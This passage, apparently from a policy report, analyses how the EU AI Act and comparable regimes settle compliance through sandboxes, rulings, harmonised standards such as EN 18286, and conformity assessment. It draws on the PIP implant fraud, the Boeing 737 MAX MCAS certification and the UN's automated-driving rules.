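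A mistake about whether a model poses systemic risk can matter more than a lenient interpretation of one duty. A developer whose weak cybersecurity plan is wrongly accepted still has to evaluate its model and report serious incidents, but if the regulator wrongly decides that the model poses no systemic risk, none of these duties apply. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU does, and to reopen the decision when the model's abilities or uses change.

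### What a sandbox can establish

When nobody has enough evidence for a ruling, the company and the regulator can work together to collect it in a time-limited regulatory sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology in 2016, following a proposal that drew on clinical trials. The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one for AI by August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

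The company and the national authority first agree on a plan. The company then tests its system in a simulation or with a limited group of real users, while the authority advises it on the law. The authority can halt the work if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and what both sides learned.

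*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) examines how a company benefits from taking part in a sandbox. Authorities can't fine the company under the Act for mistakes it makes there in good faith, but other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. But the report doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, so a notified body can still find that the system fails.

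Some scholars want exit reports to carry that presumption, because otherwise a company may have to prove the same thing twice. Ahern also notes the opposite concern, "risk-washing", in which a company uses its time in a sandbox to make a product look safer than it is. Luxembourg is trying a middle course, in which its sandbox will offer an assurance of compliance and leave certification to the notified bodies.

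The case against a presumption is currently stronger because exit reports can rest on very different kinds of work. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandboxes that mainly review law and procedure from those that also run structured technical tests. A report that identifies the exact software version, the test data and every failure can save a notified body much more work than a record of helpful meetings can.

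Even technical results may be hard to reuse. Buscemi and colleagues find that existing testing tools produce outputs in incompatible formats, so an authority can't easily compare results from different companies. Their own software converts the outputs to a common format and keeps a log that makes tampering visible. They piloted parts of it in a real sandbox, where it contributed to an official exit report, but the pilot did not test most of its other functions.

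The record of financial sandboxes is mixed. Ahern cites studies that found more investment in financial technology where regulators had introduced sandboxes. But investors may like a product more once a regulator has looked at it, so higher investment is weak evidence that the product is safe or lawful. The World Bank found that policymakers disagreed about whether sandboxes had increased competition, and that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a few companies.

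The EU has a further problem because 27 countries will be interpreting one law. If one country gave a hiring system in its sandbox a favourable report after tests that another country would consider inadequate, companies would have a reason to choose the more lenient country. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, to prevent this with common rules and guidance.

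### When to turn rulings into rules

Ruling on a single case is faster than writing a new regulation. NHTSA answered Google in twelve weeks, while its amendment to the brake standard was still a proposal a decade later. Ruling on a single case also lets a regulator look at the actual product, as the FDA did, instead of guessing what future products will be like.

The public often learns about a ruling only afterwards. The Google letter went unreported until NHTSA posted it on its website days later. NHTSA must publish the application and take comments for a commercial exemption, such as Zoox's, but it handles research and demonstration exemptions by corresponding with the applicant and sending it a letter. Without a comment period, people who share the road with the vehicle have little chance to point out a risk before the agency decides.

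Rulings can also unintentionally treat similar companies differently. Until April 2025, NHTSA offered those research and demonstration exemptions only for imported vehicles, so companies that built the same kind of vehicle in the United States couldn't use them. NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles between 2016 and 2025. It then acknowledged that it had unintentionally given foreign production an advantage, and opened the exemptions to American-built vehicles.

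Publishing the reasons reduces these problems, as it does with exceptions to guidance. The IDx-DR decision was more useful to competitors than the Google letter because the FDA turned it into requirements for a whole class of devices.

ACUS has long urged agencies to turn the policies behind repeated rulings into rules. In 1970 it recommended that the SEC do this as far as possible with the standards it applied in its no-action process. The SEC later adopted "safe harbor" rules for reselling unregistered securities. Sellers who met five objective criteria were safe, and all others had a heavy burden of proof. The SEC then stopped issuing no-action letters on the subject. ACUS judged that the SEC may have saved little, because the letters had been cheap to produce, but that sellers probably saved a good deal in legal fees.

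But ACUS doesn't recommend precise rules everywhere. In a later statement from the 1980s, it weighed the cost of writing a rule against the costs of applying it, of getting cases wrong and of people failing to comply. Precise rules made sense for American disability benefits, where 1.2 million people applied in 1980 and thousands of scattered officials had to decide consistently. They made much less sense for licensing new banks, where few people applied, a central office made the decisions, and a rigid rule could easily have let in a bank that would fail or kept out a sound one.

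Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on how many cases it will cover. Suppose, using invented figures, that each ruling costs the regulator and the applicant a combined $200,000, and that a rule would cost $5 million to write and cut the cost of each case by three-quarters. The rule would pay for itself after 34 cases. If eight frontier developers each ask one question a year, that would take more than four years, and the technology may have made the rule obsolete by then. For a question that hundreds of companies ask, such as whether a modified model counts as a new one, the rule would pay for itself almost immediately.

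The calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which could easily outweigh the administrative costs. The SEC's first safe harbor, for example, was so restrictive that it discouraged companies from raising money, and its complexity cancelled some of the savings. The SEC revised it repeatedly and moved towards a simpler test based on how long the seller had owned the securities.

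## Writing a standard that counts as compliance

A standard can settle a compliance question for a whole industry, rather than for one company as a ruling does. The EU has relied on standards for this since 1985. Under its New Approach, product laws contain only "essential requirements" and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The Commission explained this in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

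The AI Act divides the work in the same way for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness, and a harmonised standard is supposed to set out how to achieve and measure it. A company doesn't have to use the standard, but it gains the presumption of conformity if it does.

### From a request to a legal effect

Three organisations can write European harmonised standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC, which are responsible for the AI standards, are associations of national standards bodies and committees. The process has seven steps:

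1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. Its AI request, M/593, dates from 2023, before the AI Act was final, and an amendment, M/613, followed. The European Commission lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 and which has a Danish secretariat. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but don't write the text.
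3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which national bodies and other interested groups can comment.
4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote.
5. If they approve the standard, CEN and CENELEC publish it.
6. The Commission checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the law.
7. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

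The presumption of conformity begins only at the seventh step, when the Commission cites the standard, even if experts from across Europe have already approved and published it. This is easy to miss because EU law calls a standard "harmonised" if a standards body adopted it at the Commission's request, whether or not the Commission has cited it yet.

The first AI standard to complete all seven steps is EN 18286, on quality management systems. These are the policies, roles, procedures and records a company uses to make sure its products comply. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, perhaps because it counts a later formal step. It lists the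 Commission's citation as taking effect on 14 October.

Between the vote and the citation, companies could easily have thought that the standard already gave them a presumption of conformity. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), which announced the British edition on 23 July, describes the standard as providing that presumption, but it didn't take effect until twelve weeks later. This did no harm because the high-risk duties hadn't started and the Commission did cite the standard. If the Commission had found a fault, early buyers would have built their systems around a text with no special legal standing.

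The presumption also covers only the legal requirements the cited standard addresses. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 brings a presumption for Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that sells hiring software can therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have to show by other means that the software is robust enough for Article 15.

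EN 18286 is even less useful to developers of general-purpose models, because the AI standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the EU uses its code of practice instead.

### Late standards and a later law

The standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for delivering the AI standards, then a second one in August 2025. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a Cypriot newspaper report on a European Parliament research note, gives both dates. According to the note, all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026. Providers therefore had no cited standard for risk management, data, robustness or cybersecurity, where they most need a criterion.

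CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures that their technical boards adopted in October 2025 to speed up work on the standards, aiming to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then give final comments on the drafts before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would save any comments from the enquiry for the next edition.

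The second measure is riskier. Suppose somebody points out during the enquiry that a robustness test ignores a common type of attack. Normally the committee could correct the test before the vote. Under the shortcut it would publish the test uncorrected and start work on a new edition. If the Commission then cited the first edition, a provider could use the flawed test and benefit from the presumption. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but only if its review catches the flaw.

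A small drafting group may also give more influence to organisations that can pay experts to attend regularly. CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that it consulted the bodies representing consumers, workers and small firms, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The shortcut appears not to have affected EN 18286, since CEN's catalogue records a formal vote on it.

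Meanwhile the Commission proposed that the law's high-risk rules start to apply only once standards and other support were available. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for JTC 21, reported the proposal that December.

Tying the law to the standards would have spared companies from having to comply without one. It would also have given the people who write the standards some control over when the law begins, and many of them work for companies that the law will bind. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

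| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the Act lists by use | Recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Those that are products, or safety components of products, under older EU safety laws | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The legal guide warns companies not to count on another extension, although the remaining standards may not be ready in time. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. A draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 and took as long would be cited in the month the first duties begin, so companies would have almost no time to implement it.

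Postponing the duties also affects the people on whom high-risk systems are used, such as job applicants. The Act generally covers a high-risk system that a provider puts on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The sixteen-month delay for recruitment software therefore allows more systems to avoid the new duties, possibly for years.

### How definite the first standard is

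EN 18286 gives providers a detailed structure that they would otherwise have to devise themselves from the words of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft, has clauses on staff competence, data management, suppliers, testing, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An assessor can check whether a provider has a procedure for each of these.

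The Commission asked for a new standard because the existing international one wasn't suitable. ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up a management system for AI, but its aims differ from those of the AI Act. In ordinary quality management, "quality" includes what customers expect. The European draft redefines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that pleases employers but illegally disadvantages older applicants would fail this definition.

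The draft is less definite about how good a company's system must be. It defines a "quality objective" as a "measurable goal" for ensuring that the provider consistently meets the regulatory requirements throughout the system's life. According to a note, the provider sets these objectives.

Two makers of software that reads CT scans could set different goals for how well it performs after a hospital changes its scanner. One might allow the share of diseased scans the software detects to fall by at most two percentage points, and the other by at most ten. Both goals are measurable, and both companies can document them, test them and report them to management. The definition gives an assessor no number for choosing between them. She could still object that a ten-point drop is too large to meet the law's requirements, but she would have to base that judgment on something other than the definition.

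The draft's definition of "validation" has the same gap. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation also requires confirming that those requirements are "adequate for an intended purpose". The definition therefore relies on "adequate", the vague word that the standard might have been expected to explain.

The draft suggests four ways for a provider to verify that it has controlled a risk to fundamental rights. The provider "can" consult the people whom the system may affect, test the system in real conditions, ask a team of independent experts to review it, or consult the public bodies that protect those rights. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility, so an assessor can't fail a provider under this definition for omitting one of the four. The assessor can still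 ask about them, and a provider that had done none of them would need other objective evidence.

This division is defensible in a standard that covers every sector. A two-point fall might be intolerable in cancer screening and trivial in software that sorts job applications by language, so one number for both would be arbitrary. The committee will have more opportunity to include measures and test methods in the standards on accuracy and robustness, but it will have the same difficulty setting pass marks unless it writes separate limits for particular uses.

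EN 18286 therefore covers how a provider organises its decisions much more than which decisions are good enough. This fits the presumption of conformity with Article 17, which is mainly a process duty. A certificate based on EN 18286 is not evidence that a product is safe, much as a Class 0 rating gave little indication of how a whole wall would burn.

### When no standard fits

Where standards are missing, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, as a binding legal act. Following them brings a presumption of conformity, as following a cited standard does. A provider may use another method but must justify that it is at least equivalent.

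The Commission needs specific grounds to adopt common specifications in place of a standard. In the recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act, these grounds include a standard that neglects fundamental rights, one that doesn't comply with the Commission's request, and delays in adopting an appropriate standard. If the subject's technical complexity causes the delay, the Commission should take that into account before considering common specifications.

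That caution makes sense for AI. If specialists can't agree on how to test robustness, officials will probably struggle too, and they might write a bad method into law. The argument for caution is weaker when the delay comes from conflicting interests, for example when companies resist a reporting duty that everybody knows how to carry out. Common specifications could then break the deadlock. In 2026 the EU dealt with the delay mainly by postponing the duties, which gave the committees more time but left providers without an official method.

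The EU has another answer for unusual building products. Suppose a manufacturer invents an insulating panel that no harmonised standard covers. It can apply for a European Technical Assessment, which works as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies to a technical assessment body, which a member state has designated for that type of product.
2. The assessment bodies jointly agree on a document that lists the relevant characteristics, such as strength and behaviour in fire, and describes how to test each one.
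3. The body that received the application assesses the panel by these methods and reports the results.
4. The manufacturer uses the assessment to declare the panel's performance and can then put the CE mark on it, which allows it to sell the panel across the EU.

The document from the second step remains available to later applicants, so competitors can use a test method developed for one company's unusual product. The assessment bodies do not have to write a full standard first.

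A technical assessment describes how the panel performs, but it doesn't establish that this performance is enough for a particular building. The same panel might be acceptable on a garage and dangerous on a tower block. National building rules and the building's designers must determine what is enough.

The AI Act has no equivalent route for a single novel system. A provider whose product fits no standard must write its own justification, which the next provider may never see. Something like a technical assessment could work for measurable questions, such as how often an unusual medical system misses a disease. It would be harder to use for a general-purpose model, because the bodies would first have to agree which of its many characteristics to measure.

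### Questions between editions

Even a good standard leaves questions that its writers didn't foresee, and a new edition takes years. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose code for boilers and pressure vessels is more than a century old, has two ways of answering such questions.

An engineer can ask the responsible ASME committee for an interpretation. The committee explains what the existing text means, often in one word or one sentence, and ASME publishes the answer so that others can use it. An interpretation can't add or remove a requirement. NHTSA faced the same limit when Google asked about the foot brake.

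A "code case" can go further by permitting an alternative to the existing rules, usually because a new material or technique has become available. Code Case 2235, for example, let manufacturers check certain welds with ultrasound instead of radiography, which uses X-rays or gamma rays. The committee set conditions on how they did so, because it had to be satisfied that ultrasound would find dangerous flaws at least as reliably. Manufacturers didn't have to wait for the committee to rewrite the main code, and the committee could learn from their experience before rewriting it.

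A standards body can't by itself give a code case legal force. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, reviews ASME's code cases and publishes lists of those it accepts, some with extra conditions. This resembles the European Commission's review of harmonised standards, but covers one technique at a time.

The European system is less flexible. The presumption applies only to the edition the Commission cited, so JTC 21 can't extend it to a new testing method by publishing an answer to a question. It has to revise the standard, and the Commission must then review and cite the new edition. This delay is a more serious problem for AI than for a technique such as welding, because methods for attacking AI systems change within months. A provider could keep its presumption while following a test that attackers already know how to get around.

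One remedy would be to cite a stable standard for how providers choose and update their tests, and to keep the tests in a separate document that the Commission can revise quickly. But whoever controls that document would have much of the power to decide what counts as compliance, with less public scrutiny.

### Who writes the standards

The experts on JTC 21 need time, travel money and technical knowledge, which large technology companies have. A complainant argued to the European Ombudsman that such companies prevail in the drafting and that the Commission had failed to secure a balance of interests. The complainant also objected that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on the committee and whose interests each member represents, and that the minutes of its meetings were not public.

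Without such information, an outsider can't test the first claim. A list of members would show how many work for large companies, and the minutes might show whether those members' proposals usually succeed. After her office's inquiry, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her office announced the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

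JTC 21 includes academics, small firms and civil society groups, and has a task group that tries to bring in more of them. Experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, worked on EN 18286 from the start. The committee also needs companies' knowledge, such as which tests are feasible in a working product. But a seat on the committee doesn't give a consumer group the staff to read hundreds of pages of drafts, and decisions by consensus tend to favour the participants who can keep objecting longest.

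Public money helps a little. The EU-funded programme StandICT has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on information technology standards, according to the Commission. That averages about €7,800 each, which might cover some travel and a few weeks of work. A company can easily spend more than that on one employee who follows a committee full-time for a few months.

A more basic criticism is that engineers end up making value judgments. A hiring system might wrongly reject 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. A statistician can measure the four-point gap, but no technical fact determines whether it is acceptable. If the committee writes a maximum gap into a standard, a few dozen unelected experts will have made a political choice.

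If a standard leaves out the maximum, the provider chooses it, usually in private and with a financial interest in the answer. Others can at least object to a published number. The Commission's review gives some political control over the result, and legislators could reserve the most contested limits for themselves. They have so far shown little wish to do this, and they often left the wording vague because nobody could agree on a number.

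### Who can read and challenge them

Readers normally have to buy EN 18286. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the German edition from €149.80. If each of the Commission's ten subjects led to one standard at that price, a full set would cost about €1,500, and standards often refer to other standards, which could add to the total. This expense is minor for a provider compared with the cost of compliance, but it is a bigger obstacle for a journalist, or for a rejected job applicant who wants to know which tests the employer's software should have passed.

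In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court decided that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people's interest in knowing the law outweighed those commercial interests.

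The ruling gave people a strong argument for access to such standards, but it didn't end their sale, as DIN's price shows. Standards bodies object that sales help pay for their work. If governments want every cited standard to be free, they will probably have to replace some of that income. Charging experts more to take part instead would worsen the imbalance on committees.

The court had already treated harmonised standards as law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone from the company Irish Asphalt beneath a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard.

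The Court of Justice decided that it could interpret the standard. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference, and the law gave the standard its effect. The court also found that the presumption attached to the standard didn't bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for its purpose under sale of goods law. By the same reasoning, a hospital could probably still sue the seller of a faulty diagnostic system, even if the system followed every cited standard.

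Judges can therefore settle what an unclear clause means. They are less certain to strike down a citation because a test was too lenient, since courts are reluctant to overrule experts on technical questions. The Commission's review before citation will usually be the more important check.

Small firms complain instead that they must carry out a process designed around the resources of large ones. A start-up with eight employees may have to write procedures for suppliers, data, staff training and incidents before it sells anything. To limit this burden, the EN 18286 draft lets a provider take its size into account, as long as the provider keeps the rigour and protection that the law requires. The start-up must still work out for itself which simplifications an assessor will accept.

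Without a standard, the start-up could easily spend more, because it would have to find its own method. A small firm gains most from a standard that comes with worked examples, such as a complete set of records for a simple product. Committees could write these without lowering the level of protection, but the examples would be useful only if the firm's assessors also accepted them.

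## Checking conformity

A company that claims to follow a standard may be mistaken or lying, so someone has to check. How reliable the check is depends on who does it and what they examine.

### Who checks, and what they look at

The maker can check its own product, which it knows best, but it loses money if the product fails the check. A customer can check what it buys, though mainly for its own benefit. A bank buying credit-scoring software will look harder for errors that lose it money than for errors that deny loans to creditworthy applicants. An independent body has less at stake in the result, although the maker usually pays its fee.

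Any of them can examine three things:

- **A product sample.** A laboratory crashes a car or burns a wall panel. This reveals real performance, but only for that sample and those conditions. Copies of a program are identical, so one copy can represent all the others until the next update.
- **A design file.** The assessor reads drawings, calculations and test reports. She may find a flaw that no affordable test would trigger, but she has to trust that the product matches the file.
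- **A management system.** The auditor looks at how the company assigns responsibilities, approves designs and handles complaints. One audit can cover hundreds of products, including some that don't exist yet.

The breadth of a management-system audit also makes its certificate weak evidence about any one product. Auditors work from samples of records. Suppose an AI company released 200 updates in a year and skipped its own risk review for four of them. An auditor who picks five updates at random has a 90% chance of missing all four. Even if the company reviewed all 200, the auditor would learn only that the reviews took place, and the reviewers may still have been wrong about the product.

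### Who checks the checkers

Accreditation checks whether an assessor is competent and impartial. Each EU country has a national accreditation body, which examines the qualifications of staff at laboratories and certifiers, watches them work and returns periodically. Accreditation bodies from different countries also review one another.

Designation is a government's decision to give an assessor legal powers. A member state designates a notified body for particular kinds of product, often relying on the body's accreditation, and supervises it afterwards.

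At each level of this chain, people mostly check the procedures of the level below and rarely repeat its work. Accreditation is therefore rather like a management-system certificate for assessors and has the same weakness, since a competent, accredited body can still approve a bad product.

### The wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to at least 300,000 women worldwide. Its notified body, the German testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system and examined a design file that specified a medical-grade silicone gel. But for years, PIP filled most of its implants with its own cheaper industrial gel.

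TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors never tested an implant or inspected the company's business records. EU law at the time didn't expressly require them to do either.

Both checks would have been cheap. If half of a factory's implants contain the wrong gel, five implants bought at random from hospitals have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. A company that sells 50,000 implants of 300 grams each needs 15 tonnes of gel, so invoices for only 3 tonnes of the approved gel would suggest that it used something else in the rest.

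French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The German courts dismissed Schmitt's claim, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

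The Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required them at least once every five years, with tests of samples, and tightened the supervision of notified bodies. Under the stricter system, notified bodies couldn't handle all the applications in time, which was one reason the EU later postponed the deadlines for older devices.

### The AI Act's two procedures

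The AI Act applies this older product-safety system to high-risk AI. The provider completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE marking. As Ahern points out, the Act doesn't require a public authority to evaluate and authorise each system.

Most providers can do the whole assessment themselves through a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for the product, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) breaks the work into questions, such as whether the provider has a risk management system and whether it used high-quality datasets.

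Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the management system and the technical documentation. The use of the system largely determines which procedure applies:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider, even where no standard exists |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
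| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products under older EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The first row is hard to justify by the need for outside judgment, because a provider of hiring software decides for itself whether the software's robustness is "appropriate", and may do so without a standard. The provider risks a fine if an authority later disagrees, but the authority has to notice the problem first, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the mistake.

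### A face recognition system goes through the procedure

Suppose a company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned fans, in a country whose other laws allow this. The software identifies people in a crowd without their active involvement, so it counts as remote biometric identification, unlike software that only confirms that a phone's user is its owner.

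The company must next find out whether it can avoid a notified body. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, says that biometric systems must go through Annex VII, the assessment by a notified body, when the relevant standards or common specifications aren't available. Avoiding that assessment depends on standards for the product itself, and the only AI standard the Commission has cited, EN 18286, covers the provider's management system. The company would therefore need a notified body if the duties applied in December 2026. They begin in December 2027, and the missing standards may be available by then, which would let the company choose whether to use one. If the software were for the police, a public market surveillance authority would take the notified body's place.

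The company then assembles its file. This includes:

- the system's purpose, design and version;
- how the company trained it, and on what data;
- test results, including accuracy for different groups of people;
- the risks the company identified and what it did about them;
- how people can oversee the system, and how the company will monitor it after sale.

The company applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page lists what the assessor may demand. She can have full access to the training and test data where she needs it, and can ask for more evidence or tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy her, she must run adequate tests herself. She can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways to verify conformity.

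For this software, she might begin with false alarms. If 40,000 people enter the stadium and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, the guards will stop four innocent people. If five banned fans also turn up and the software catches 90% of them, almost half of its alarms will be false. She would also want the rates for each group. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 people in a group that makes up a tenth of the crowd, and still one in 10,000 of everyone else. That group would produce four false alarms, more than the rest of the crowd combined.

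She can demand all these figures, but the annex doesn't specify which ones are good enough. VDE expects a forthcoming standard for assessors, prEN 18285, to list the types of evidence for each requirement and make assessments more consistent. Two assessors would then be more likely to ask for the same tests, though they could still disagree about whether the results are good enough.

If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and any conditions, and is valid for up to four years. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the company must retrain the software before applying again. AI agents may be hard to identify on a certificate. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently satisfy the Act.

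Annex VII improves on the system that failed in the PIP case by expressly letting the assessor test the product. But after certification it requires only "periodic audits", in which further tests are optional, and it doesn't mention surprise visits. A dishonest company could show its assessor one version of the software and sell another. The assessor could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved version and comparing it with copies taken from customers.

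Once the standards exist, a biometrics company that follows them can do without an outside assessor. If the standards are as open-ended as the draft of EN 18286, the company will set its own pass marks and judge for itself whether it has met them.

### How a flight-control function outgrew its review

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

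In the first design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated when the measured angle of the wing to the airflow and the measured acceleration were both high, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions, removed the acceleration requirement and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees. After these changes, a single faulty angle sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly.

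The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed change, but key engineers responsible for the safety review did not. Boeing hadn't fully updated the safety analysis it gave them, and it had spread its descriptions of MCAS over several documents. Nobody at the FAA assessed the changed function as a whole. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

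The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The same thing happened in March 2019 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The pilots lost control both times, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

Delegation made some sense, because the FAA could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better. But those engineers also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, which congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the delegated employees who replied reported undue pressure.

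Regulators grounded the aircraft. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time it detects that the nose is too high. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA, gives the FAA a say in which employees may act on the agency's behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. It also limits how much the FAA can delegate when a design has new or unusual features.

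A developer could repeat Boeing's mistake without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an assessor might review an AI agent that can only draft payments, and the developer might later let it send them. The model and its test scores are the same, but an error that an employee would have corrected now costs money. An assessor needs a current list of what the system can do, with every new or expanded capability marked, and somebody has to reread the whole safety analysis when the list changes.

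### The UN's rules for self-driving vehicles

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They cover vehicles that do all the driving in at least some conditions, and they combine more kinds of check than the AI Act does. A company seeking approval for a robotaxi would go through four of them:

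1. The authority audits the company's safety management system. This covers the vehicle's whole life, including how the company finds hazards and learns from incidents.
2. The company submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. The authority assesses whether it shows that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, on the roads and in the weather for which the company designed it.
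3. The authority runs its own tests to confirm the claims. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, it may choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the car's intended conditions. If the company excludes heavy snow, for example, the authority can test what the car does when snow begins to fall.
4. The company monitors its cars in service, reports serious events promptly and sends in regular data on trends.

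Each check can expose a weakness in another. The authority's tests may contradict the safety case, and crashes in service may show that the tests were too easy. PIP's notified body could examine a management system and a file, but it never compared either with the product.

The companies' own evidence must also come from several kinds of test. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists simulation, controlled testing and real-world data, none of which is sufficient alone. A company that relies on simulation must show that its simulator is credible. Under the draft guidance, a company whose car crashes during testing should find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show what it has fixed.

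GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative telling the forum that the automated driving rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The drafters seem to have found such criteria hard to write. For tests of how the car hands control back to a person or copes without one, they removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on how much testing is "sufficient", and instead encourage companies to explain their choice of scenarios.

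Countries will also apply the rules differently. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions. One is a binding regulation for countries such as Japan and the EU's members, which approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Companies avoid repeating the process, but one lenient authority could let a weak system into many countries. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China may adopt through their own laws. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Consumer Reports warns that a safety case there could become an "unreviewed self-attestation" without independent assessment.

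The binding version was not yet in force in December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that this would take about a month, but a formal notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object, after which the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. There is therefore no record yet of how well the combination works, although the EU has had similar rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

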